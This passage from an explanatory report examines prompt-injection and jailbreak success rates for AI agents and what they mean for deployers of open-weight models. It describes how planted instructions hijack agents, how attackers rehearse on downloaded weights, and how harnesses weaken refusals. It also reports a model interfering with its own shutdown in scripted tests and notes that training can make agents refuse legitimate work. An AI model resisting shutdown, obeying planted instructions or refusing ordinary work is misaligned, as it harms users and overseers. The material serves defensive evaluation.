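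*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in early 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests used AgentDojo, a set of four simulated environments in which an agent handles tasks such as office work and banking. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks for this model, using some of the office tasks to develop them and the rest to test them. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, even though they were designed only for the office tasks.

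Many published rates still come from fixed collections of attacks, which can make the rate too low or too high. Old attacks make a new model look safer than it is if its developer has trained it to resist them, while using attacks already known to work raises the rate. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, Kimi K2's rate was 30%, up from 4.8% in the competition. Qwen3 VL 235B's rate in the rerun was 53%, and Opus 4.5's was only 2.5%.

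Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, includes both kinds of test. In the desktop test, Shade trained directly on the test cases. In the coding test, it trained against earlier models and then used the resulting attacks on the new one, which is a weaker challenge. Even so, attacks on Opus 4.8, a newer model than Opus 4.6, succeeded in 7.03% of coding attempts and 23 of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan designed Shade to keep improving, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic's models got worse after February. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in only 0.56% of attempts and 13 of 40 scenarios.

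Success rates from adaptive attacks matter most for open-weight models because an attacker can download the model and practise on a private copy as often as they like, without a provider monitoring them or suspending their account.

### What repeated attempts do to the rate

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one tells us nothing about the next. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

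1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For Opus 4.6 on the desktop, the probability *p* that a single attempt succeeds is 0.178, and the attacker reached 78.6% of its goals after 200 attempts. If attempts were independent and each had this same probability, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.822^10, or about 86%, after ten attempts and almost 100% after 200. It would reach 78.6% after about eight.

The formula fails because 17.8% is an average over cases that differ greatly. In three of the 14 cases, all 200 attempts apparently failed. If each attempt on one of those cases had even a 1.5% chance of success, 200 independent attempts would all fail only about 5% of the time. The real chance in those three was probably lower, and the chance in some of the others must have been well above 17.8%. The attempts also aren't independent, since the attacker learns from its failures and may try many variations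 on the same idea.

Opus 5's desktop attack success rate averaged 0.54%, or about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts. All of the successes came from one of the 14 cases, where roughly 7.5% of attempts succeeded, so no case had a rate close to the average.

Other tests have the same pattern. CAISI repeated five attack tasks 25 times each. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Opus 4.5's results on a Gray Swan benchmark after one, ten and 100 attempts. For the Opus 5 card, Anthropic used a newer benchmark with 1,130 attacks from a follow-up to the Arena. The test included GPT-5.6 Sol, a hosted OpenAI model.

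| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI's five tasks | 57% | 25 | Almost 100% | 80% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, desktop | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Arena follow-up | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
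| Opus 5, Arena follow-up | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates the success rate every time, and for Opus 4.5 the error grows with the number of attempts. It is still a useful warning that a low rate for one attempt can become a high rate for many, but it can't replace a test with repeated attempts.

The number of attempts to allow for depends on the deployment. A stranger can easily send an email assistant 200 messages, although someone may notice. An attacker who plants text on a popular web page gets one attempt at every agent that reads it. If 0.5% of attempts succeed and 1,000 agents read the page, the attacker would hijack about five of them, and may not need to hijack any particular agent.

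An average can also hide how much damage each successful attack would do. CAISI's five tasks included sending a harmless email to a stranger, running a malicious program, and stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but running the malicious program succeeded more often than most of the tasks, and stealing files succeeded less often. CAISI points out that even a low success rate for stealing large amounts of data is a reason to defend against it. For someone deploying an email assistant, the rate at which attacks made an agent send out private data is therefore more useful than the average, if the tester published it.

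### Settings and safeguards

In the Arena, attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on agents that called tools such as email or shopping functions, 3.13% on agents that operated a computer through its screen, and 2.51% on coding agents. Not every model followed this order; attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded more often when it operated a computer (16.2%) than when it called tools (8.9%).

The attack success rate for Opus 4.8 varied more between settings. With extended thinking and no safeguards, it was 7.03% in the coding test and 31.5% in a browser test with attacks from professional testers. The two tests used different attackers, so the setting may not explain the whole gap. VentureBeat reports that other developers do not break down their results by setting in this way, which makes their averages harder to apply to a particular agent.

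OpenAI separates some results by how the injection reaches the model. According to NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 for resisting injections that arrived through connectors, which are ready-made links to outside services. It scored 0.910 when they arrived through function calling, where the model requests tools that a deployer has defined. A company building its own email assistant around a downloaded model will usually define the tools itself, so function-calling scores are probably the better guide.

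A developer's safeguards can affect the attack success rate as much as the setting does. For Opus 4.5 in a browser, Anthropic measured a rate of 8.0% without safeguards, 7.6% with its old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. It counted only attacks that the model encountered, so text on pages the agent never opened didn't lower the rate. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic's strongest safeguards reduced the browser rate from 31.5% to 0.08% for Opus 4.8, and from 3.70% to zero across 129 scenarios for Opus 5.

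These reductions are impressive, but downloaded weights don't include the safeguards, so the rates without them are the right ones for comparing an open-weight model with a hosted one. Also, zero successes in 129 scenarios is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 2% of scenarios, even if future attacks resemble those in the test.

### Direct and indirect injection

Success rates for indirect injection can be very different from those for direct injection, where the hostile instruction is in the user's own message.

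TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) covers results that OpenAI added to its GPT-5.6 system card in August 2026. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, which OpenAI generated with an automated attacker. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on average, about 75 times as often. The ratio is only a rough guide, because the two sets of attacks may have differed in quality as well as in how they reached the model. But a company that read only the direct figure would badly underestimate the risk to an agent that reads strangers' emails.

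The gap seems to have continued with GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI described in a report in October 2026. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives scores equivalent to failure rates of 0.01% for direct attacks and 2.87% for indirect ones. The second figure is less certain because Cross took it from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests also rank the three GPT-5.6 models in opposite orders:

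| Model | OpenAI's indirect tests, average rate (TechRepublic) | Arena follow-up, success within 15 attempts (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Luna is the most resistant of the three in OpenAI's tests and the least resistant in Anthropic's. Both results could be correct, because the companies used different attacks and counted attempts differently. Anthropic tested its competitors' models through their public services, which may have had filters running, and its own models without additional safeguards. If this difference had any effect, it should have put Anthropic's models at a disadvantage, but Opus 5 still had the lowest attack success rate in Anthropic's tests.

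Attack success rates in system cards from different dates may not be comparable, even when one developer published them all. Anthropic and Gray Swan corrected grading errors in an earlier benchmark, and Anthropic warned that its new figures might not match its old ones. OpenAI says the figures for earlier models in its GPT-5.6 card come from recent versions of those models and may differ slightly from the figures it published before.

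### Chat tests of open-weight models

The best-known attack success rates for open-weight models often come from chat tests. In November 2025, Chang, Conley and colleagues tested eight such models for Cisco in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts designed to make it break its safety rules, then ran conversations in which an automated attacker tried to do the same over several turns. Another language model judged the responses.

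| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | 4.2 times |
| Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | 16.70% | 87.02% | 5.2 times |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% | 6.8 times |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% | 4.4 times |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% | 8.5 times |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% | 6.5 times |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% | 6.2 times |
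| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 15.33% | 25.86% | 1.7 times |

The average attack success rate rose from 13.11% for single prompts to 64.21% for conversations. Chang and colleagues describe the increase as between two and ten times, but their figures range from 1.7 to 8.5 times. They suggest that the differences between models partly reflect how much each developer prioritised safety. That may be right, but Gemma-3-1B-IT is also very small and may sometimes have failed to produce harmful material because it wasn't capable of it.

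Chang and colleagues used a testing product that Cisco sells, and they recommend that organisations consider buying AI security products. They also acknowledge that the judge may have produced false positives and false negatives. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a fivefold increase in the average.

These figures are weak evidence of how easily an agent can be hijacked. Chang and colleagues refer to both prompt injection and jailbreaks, but they mostly measured jailbreaking, and they didn't give the models any email from a stranger to read. A stranger also usually can't steer a conversation with an email assistant over many turns, unless it replies to them automatically.

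The results are more useful to a company that lets customers chat with its model, because customers can keep rephrasing a request. For that company, gpt-oss-20b's 39.66% is a much better guide than its 6.35%.

### Reading a published rate

Before relying on an attack success rate, a deployer should check:

- **The attacker's position.** Rates for jailbreaks or direct injection don't apply to instructions planted in an email.
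- **The definition of success.** A test that also requires the agent to hide the attack will give a lower rate than one that counts every harmful action.
- **The denominator.** It may be attempts, submissions, attacks the model encountered or whole scenarios.
- **The number of attempts and scenarios.** The rate after one attempt can be far below the rate after 100, and a percentage based on 14 scenarios is imprecise.
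- **The attacks.** Old attacks, or attacks built for another model, may miss weaknesses that an adaptive attacker would find.
- **The setting.** The tools in the test should resemble the ones the deployer's agent will use.
- **The safeguards.** Anyone running downloaded weights should use the rate without the developer's safeguards.
- **The tester and the version.** Developers have an interest in how their own models and their competitors' models score, and figures from different cards may not be comparable.

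## Why the rates stay above zero

Attackers succeeded against every model in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, including the one Meta had trained specifically to resist them. Developers have since lowered the rates, in some cases by a lot, but they still can't guarantee that a model will ignore a planted instruction, partly because of how language models read text.

### One sequence of tokens

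A language model processes its prompt as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. In the email assistant, this sequence includes the deployer's rules, the worker's request and the supplier's message, so any of them can influence the prediction.

Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, and programmers found a reliable fix. The attacker types database commands into a form meant only for data, such as a customer's name. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command separate from the data, so the database never runs the data as a command. The NCSC's David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent because they make no inherent distinction between data and instructions.

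Role markers, such as those in the harmony format, are tokens in the same sequence as the text they label, so they don't enforce a boundary. The model has to learn from examples that text marked as a tool result has less authority than text marked as a user's request. Even if a well-written harness stops outsiders from adding real markers to an email, the model can still obey the email's ordinary text.

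Changing the model's design might help. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a word normally gets the same embedding whether the user or a stranger wrote it. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes rotating the embeddings of all data, so that "send" gets a different embedding in an email than in a user's request. An attacker can't undo the rotation by choosing other words. But the model still has to learn what the difference means, and a deployer can't add the rotation to a downloaded model without retraining it. The *ASIDE* experiments used about 52,000 training examples.

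### Training a model to rank instructions

Developers mostly rely on instruction-hierarchy training, which teaches a model whose instructions to follow when they conflict. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe OpenAI's version, which uses the same order as gpt-oss: system, developer, user, tool. They define the correct behaviour by starting with every possible response and going through the roles from the top. At each role, the rule is:

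allowed responses = responses allowed so far ∩ responses this role accepts, if any satisfy both; otherwise, ignore this role's instruction

Suppose the system message forbids sharing customer records, the worker asks the model to reply to a supplier, and the supplier's email contains a request for the records. The model can't satisfy all three, so it should ignore the supplier's request and reply without the records.

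The rule is less helpful if the email asks the assistant to copy its reply to another address. Nobody has forbidden that, so the rule, read literally, would allow it. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) also counts an action as a conflict if it goes beyond what the user or deployer authorised. This definition is sensible, but it requires the model to judge what the worker would have wanted.

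Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a hosted OpenAI model, on simple tasks such as keeping a PIN secret. A second model wrote attacks, tested them on GPT-5-Mini during training and revised them. Ordinary code checked whether GPT-5-Mini had followed the higher-priority instruction. The trained model got a perfect score on OpenAI's internal set of fixed prompt injections, up from 44%.

The trained model did less well against people who could revise their attacks. Guo and colleagues recruited 127 workers and offered a bounty, usually $510, for each combination of model and task type, to be split among the successful attackers. Attacks succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before the training and 11.7% after it, even though the workers made more attempts per task against the trained model (52 on average, up from 33). Most of the tasks tested whether the model would follow its rules, not whether a stranger's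 email could hijack an agent, so the 11.7% doesn't apply directly to an email assistant. The training clearly helped, but the model clearly wasn't secure, despite its perfect score on fixed attacks.

Kariyappa and Suh studied how this kind of training fails. A model may overlook an instruction, rank the instructions wrongly, or rank them correctly in its reasoning but still break the rule. In one case, a model wrote in its reasoning that it must not reveal a secret code and then included the code in its answer.

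Failures also became more common as more text separated the conflicting instructions. In one test, the system message told Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight model from Google, to answer only in English, and a later message asked for French. The model followed the system message 61.7% of the time with one harmless exchange in between, but never with eight. When asked directly, it could still detect the conflict almost every time, which suggests that a separate check for conflicts could catch some failures that the model's training doesn't prevent. The test is artificial, but an agent's prompt also grows as it works, so a rule at the start may be less effective after twenty tool calls.

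### Useful requests and planted ones can look the same

An agent is useful because it acts on what it reads. If a worker asks the email assistant to deal with a supplier's message, the assistant has to work out what the supplier wants and do at least some of it.

Kariyappa and Suh give the example of an email in which an outsider asks when a company will release its next model. If the user asks the agent to summarize new emails, the question is only information to report. If the user asks the agent to respond to them, the question becomes a request to act on, and it may conflict with a company rule against sharing project details. A filter given only the email can't distinguish these cases.

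Sometimes even the whole conversation isn't enough to show whether a request is genuine. Suppose the supplier confirms the delivery date, asks for the latest order form, and wants the reply copied to a new colleague in its warehouse. Most workers would want the assistant to do all this. But a thief with access to the supplier's mailbox could send the same message, and the colleague's address could be the thief's. The assistant would need information from outside the conversation, such as a staff list or a phone call to the supplier.

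Hijacking is harder to train against than jailbreaks because a model can refuse a harmful request from its user, but an agent has to ignore the planted instruction and still use the information around it. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warns that training which scores only the final outcome can teach an agent to give up whenever something looks suspicious. Any stranger could then stop the agent from working by sending it a suspicious email.

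Making a model more robust can make it much less helpful. Guo and colleagues included exercises in which the model failed if it refused a harmless request. When they left these out, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the model's helpfulness score on safety tests fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

Better training can reduce the conflict, though. He et al. trained agents to check whether each action serves the user's request, and scored individual tokens instead of only the outcome. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that after this training, Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86%.

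More capable models don't seem to be easier to hijack in general. In the Arena, Dziemian and colleagues found a weak negative correlation (−0.31) between models' scores on a difficult science test and attack success rates, though with only 13 models it could easily be chance. They concluded that a model's family and training mattered more than its capability.

Deployers can also avoid much of the conflict by giving the agent a narrower job. For example, an assistant that only summarises emails never needs to follow instructions in them.

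### Attacks outside the training set

Developers usually train a model to resist injection by collecting attacks that work and teaching the model to ignore them. The model may then resist similar attacks but not different ones, and an attacker needs to find only one that still works.

Collecting more attacks to train on doesn't necessarily solve this. He and colleagues ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the practice tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. They then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three unfamiliar kinds of attack. The most effective of these succeeded 47.5% of the time against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection, and 27.5% of the time against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

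He and colleagues think this happened partly because the attackers kept rewording a few successful strategies. Both tools had checks meant to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording rather than in how the attacks worked. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Zorz notes that the two rates represent 19 and 11 successes on 40 tasks, all chosen because simple attacks had already worked on them, and that the pattern appeared in three of four setups.

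When He and colleagues rewarded their own attacker for finding new strategies, the resulting defence was much stronger. Zorz reports that standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the two small models trained this way. Attackers that could revise their attempts about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. More varied training therefore seems well worth doing, but it doesn't cover everything a persistent attacker might try.

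### What an attacker gains from the weights

Attackers can practise on a private copy of an open-weight model and then send the target only the attack that worked best, so the deployer may see a single email.

Several results suggest that this advantage is real. In the Arena, the number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. Guo and colleagues also trained an attacking model against a fixed copy of their hardened model, much as someone with downloaded weights could. The attacker's success rate started low but gradually rose. Adding a second model to check the answers kept the rate lower.

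Attacks found in private are also fairly reusable. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models they had originally worked against. For several models, including the open-weight Qwen3 VL 235B, at least half of the attacks worked again. Someone who has already found a working attack on a private copy may therefore be much more likely to succeed than the average success rate per attempt suggests.

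The weights also let an attacker calculate how small changes to a prompt affect the model's output, instead of relying on trial and error. This may help less with agents than with chatbots. These methods don't directly apply to agents, as He and colleagues point out, because the calculation can't pass through the tool calls between one piece of text and the next.

Attacks developed on an open-weight model seem to be of little use against the strongest hosted models. None of the successful attacks on Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, though 25% to 64% worked on more vulnerable models. Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. A company running an open-weight model may therefore face attacks developed on stronger models as well as on its own.

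These experiments don't measure how often criminals practise on downloaded models, or how much that practice helps them against a real company. Anthropic argues that real attackers are at a disadvantage because they don't know the target's setup and because repeated attempts make detection more likely. Practising on a private copy largely removes the risk of detection from repeated attempts, but the attacker still doesn't know the deployer's standing instructions, tools or filters, because the copy doesn't include them. A deployer can also fine-tune its model so that the attacker's copy no longer matches it exactly, but attacks developed on the original would probably still work fairly often.

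### Can better models solve the problem?

David C of the NCSC calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks prompt injection may never be fully solved in the way SQL injection was. He argues that training a model to favour instructions over data can make attacks harder, but that the underlying technology doesn't distinguish between the two. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that it may not be a good use for a language model.

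Some people at Anthropic are much more optimistic. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu as saying "we've pretty much mitigated every attack" in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* suggests something similar about browser agents, though it notes OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that injection may never be fully solved.

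The published trend is mostly downward when the same test covers an older and a newer model:

| Test, without added safeguards for Claude | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Arena follow-up, success within 15 attempts | Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Opus 5: 2.0% |
| Arena follow-up, success within 15 attempts | GPT-5.5: 20.8% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 20.0% |
| Desktop, success per attempt | Opus 4.8: 7.14% | Opus 5: 0.54% |
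| Rerun of successful Arena attacks | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 45% | Gemini 3 Pro: 16% |

The Gemini comparison somewhat overstates the newer model's advantage, because the rerun included attacks that people had found on Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of a later Anthropic system card, reports a further improvement in resistance to indirect injection.

These figures suggest that training can achieve more than small gains. The desktop rate fell by a factor of 13 from one Opus model to the next. But progress is uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol was hardly better than its predecessor. Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, did nearly as well as Opus 5 in the Arena follow-up, yet attacks on it succeeded 29.7% of the time in the browser test without safeguards.

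Falling rates are also compatible with the NCSC's position that nobody can guarantee a rate of zero. The zero in The Decoder's article is for Opus 5 with Anthropic's strongest safeguards. Without them, attackers succeeded in 11 of the 129 browser scenarios. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses, but the optimists' figures also come largely from a company testing its own products.

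The lack of an enforced boundary, which the NCSC's argument rests on, explains why there is no guarantee, but it doesn't show that the rate can't become low enough for many uses. A design like the one in *ASIDE* might also weaken the argument's premise. Still, the NCSC's view is for now the safer basis for building an agent, especially with an open-weight model. Most of the published improvement is in hosted models, and a deployer running last year's weights doesn't benefit without switching to a newer model or retraining the old one.

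### What zero successes can show

The strongest evidence for the optimists comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Auto mode scans incoming material for planted instructions and checks the agent's actions before they run. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test it with 72 injection scenarios, each repeated ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested. Even without the safeguards, the average success rate was 0.09%.

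Zero successes don't prove that the true rate is zero. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, at which *n* independent attempts would all fail only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If all 720 independent attempts fail, the upper limit on the true success rate is 3/720, or about 0.4%. A higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. A deployer whose agent reads 1,000 similar attacks could still expect up to about four to succeed.

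But the attempts probably weren't independent, because ten runs of one scenario have a lot in common. If the repeats added no new information, the test would amount to 72 attempts, and the limit would be about 4%. The appropriate limit is probably between that and the limit for independent attempts. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent attempts without a success, which is more than most published tests include.

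The limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test. Trajectory Labs used attacks developed against Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't among those tested, so the result is weak evidence about attackers who target the newer models directly. Heaton (2026) reports in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that security researcher Johann Rehberger later designed an attack specifically for Claude Code in auto mode, which succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of runs.

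## Why a tested model and a deployed system behave differently

Even an accurate attack success rate can mislead a deployer, because the tester usually measured a different system from the one the deployer runs. The tester may have run filters that don't come with the download, or used a different harness. The deployer may also have changed the model since downloading it.

### The same model with and without guardrails

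Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) provides the most direct comparison. Concordia, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing, tested the August 2026 version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro with and without additional guardrails. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment for a fee agreed in advance, but Concordia designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. Concordia may still want more work from DeepSeek, though its results are unflattering to the company.

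Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reports 36 evaluations, of which 16 test what the model can do, 13 test how it tends to behave, and seven test how well it resists attacks. They cover cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia also compared V4 Pro with its April version, with two other Chinese models (GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3) and with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

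Concordia scored safety out of 100. Jailbreaks adapted to the model lowered the score by roughly 40 to 65 points, depending on the area. Guardrails raised resistance to attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. Guardrails therefore seem to have made up less than half of the loss in the area where they helped least.

DeepSeek's V4 Pro interfered with its own shutdown in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. According to Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, the researchers cautioned that these were scripted tests, not live use. Concordia adds that the model often showed signs of recognising this kind of test, so its behaviour in ordinary work could differ from both figures.

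With guardrails on, V4 Pro was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. Without them, it broke safety rules much more often, and this second result applies to a fresh download. Even so, the test was fairly lenient for a downloaded model, because Concordia ran it through an API (an interface that lets software query a hosted model) and didn't retrain the model to remove its refusals.

These results are mainly about misuse. Concordia's attackers were users trying to get forbidden help, and none of the five areas covers attacks in which a stranger's email redirects an agent.

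A developer's own service doesn't always provide strong protection either. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a study for the research organisation FAR.AI, reports attacks on the April version of V4 Pro through DeepSeek's official API. The model refused every direct harmful request, but the three attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested. The most successful was a jailbreak already published for an older DeepSeek model, and it took about 15 minutes of effort. A deployer that had tested only direct requests would have concluded that the model refused all harmful requests.

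Concordia found that the safety of DeepSeek V4 Pro improved substantially between the April and August versions, but a company still running the April version has that version's weaknesses. Both versions have the same name, so a deployer should check which one a published result refers to.

### The same model in a different harness

*AgentS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested how much safety depends on the harness by pairing five models with four harnesses: Hermes, OpenClaw, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each of its 328 cases added one attack to one of 76 workplace tasks. The attack could be in the user's message, an uploaded file, a web page, the agent's memory, an outside tool, or a skill, which is a bundle of instructions and scripts that extends what an agent can do. Each of the 20 pairings ran every case once, for 6,560 runs.

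The agent did something unsafe in 4,461 runs, or 68%. This is far above the rates in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, partly because Zhou and colleagues counted prohibited attempts that came to nothing. They also wrote each attack to fit the task, knowing which harness they were attacking. To compare pairings, they left out runs with unclear results and safe runs in which the agent may never have met the attack:

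conditional rate = unsafe runs ÷ (unsafe runs + safe runs in which the agent demonstrably met the attack)

The conditional rate ranged from 58.02% to 93.65% across the 20 model-harness pairings, but that range reflects differences in both models and harnesses. With Qwen3.7-Plus as the model in both harnesses, the rate was 58.02% in OpenClaw and 63.88% in Codex. This gap of about six points is small enough to be chance, since each pairing ran each of its 328 cases only once.

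The harness rankings changed from model to model, which is better evidence that the harness matters. OpenClaw had the lowest rate with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3.7-Plus, while Hermes had the lowest with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A deployer therefore can't pick the safest harness without knowing which model will run in it. The model mattered too, as Qwen3.7-Plus had the lowest rate of the five models in every harness.

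*HarnessRisk* (2026) reports a much larger effect, with one model's attack success rate varying more than fourfold between harnesses. GLM-5.2 looked safest in the Nanobot harness, while MiniMax M3 looked safest in OpenClaw and Hermes. The two benchmarks don't necessarily conflict, because no pairing in *AgentS4D* had a conditional rate below 58%, which made a fourfold difference arithmetically impossible there.

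*HarnessRisk* divides an agent's work into phases, and attacks in the configuration phase had the highest average success rate in all three harnesses compared. This is a problem for deployers who write their own configuration, but they can also fix some of it themselves.

As open-weight models improve, deployers may gain more from comparing harnesses. In tests of coding agents, *V³AST-Bench* (2026) found that the harness affected the safety of stronger models more than that of weaker ones. The weaker models did harm in every harness, so switching harnesses helped little.

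Many published comparisons change the model and the harness together. *HarnessSafe* (2026) tests attacks that work through things an agent keeps or reuses, such as its memory and skills. The attacks succeeded 1.27% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, 3.96% against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and 10.81% against the open-weight Kimi K3 in Hermes. Kimi K3 may be more vulnerable than the other two models, or Hermes may protect it less well. Attacks succeeded more often against Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol than against Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Codex scored better at containing attacks early, so the ranking of these two depends on the measure.

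A harness can also weaken a model's refusals. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares models on their own with the same models inside five harnesses built for scientific work. These are the results when an automated attacker kept revising its harmful requests:

| Model | Attack success rate, model alone | Attack success rate in the five harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 38% to 60% |
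| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10% | 28% to 66% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2% | 8% to 30% |

The effect was much less consistent for simpler attacks, which succeeded more often in some harnesses and less often in others. With no attack, models in one harness, STELLA, complied with harmful requests as often as they did alone, or slightly less often. All three models in the table are hosted, but there is no obvious reason why open-weight models would be immune. A harness adds its own instructions, tools and role, so the model receives a very different prompt than it does in a chat test. A developer's 2% figure may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves as an agent.

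Deployers also can't judge safety by whether the agent does its job. In *AgentS4D*, the agents completed the user's task in 97% of the unsafe runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Hermes had the highest completion rate of any pairing, 98.48%, and about 90% of its completed runs were unsafe. An email assistant could write every reply correctly during a month's trial while also forwarding mail to a stranger.

The test conditions in *AgentS4D* differ from a real deployment in ways that can both understate and overstate the risk. Zhou and colleagues used fixed attacks, and an attacker who adapted them would probably do better. They also had software answer the harnesses' permission prompts, so the results don't account for the actions a careful human would have stopped.

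### Tests with the safeguards off

Testers sometimes switch off a model's safeguards. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, assessed the cyberattack skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) compared it with closed models from US companies. The testers disabled the closed models' system-level safeguards because refusals would otherwise have hidden some of what those models could do.

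K3 was clearly behind the most capable US models. In a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a full attack takes 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average, while those models reached step 28.5. On 41 tasks about exploiting flaws in a browser component, the best models ran arbitrary code in 20 on average, and K3 did so in none.

These figures help estimate how much damage a model could do if its safeguards failed, but they don't describe the products people use. The public versions of the US models have their safeguards on, so an ordinary customer who asked for the same attacks would be refused more often. The K3 figures don't measure a self-hosted agent either. The testers published them before Moonshot's planned release of the weights, and Moonshot's hosting limited which tests they could run. A company that later downloaded K3 would run it in its own harness, with its own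 guardrails or none.

UK AISI and CAISI also found that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. A criminal might therefore get more help from K3 than from a more capable hosted model that refuses. The assessment doesn't measure how often the US models would refuse with their safeguards on, so it doesn't show which product is more useful to an attacker.

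K3's willingness to attempt cyberattacks also matters to companies that have no interest in them. The simulated attack begins after the attacker has gained access to the network, and a coding agent inside a company already has that access. If a planted instruction hijacks an agent running K3, the deployer shouldn't count on the model to refuse the next step. K3 completed the whole simulated attack in only one of ten attempts, on a network with no active defenders and a deliberately built route through it. A real network should be harder to attack, but limiting the agent's permissions is a much better safeguard than relying on the model to refuse.

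Test settings affect ordinary performance scores as well. In DeepSeek's own tests, the April version of V4 Pro performed roughly level with US models that were two months old. In CAISI's tests (2026), it performed level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. The gap seems to come mainly from the choice of tests, since CAISI included some that weren't public. CAISI also notes that its scores on one well-known coding test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in the system prompt, the surrounding software and how much text the model may process. Those settings could plausibly also affect how many attacks a model resists.

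### Changes after the download

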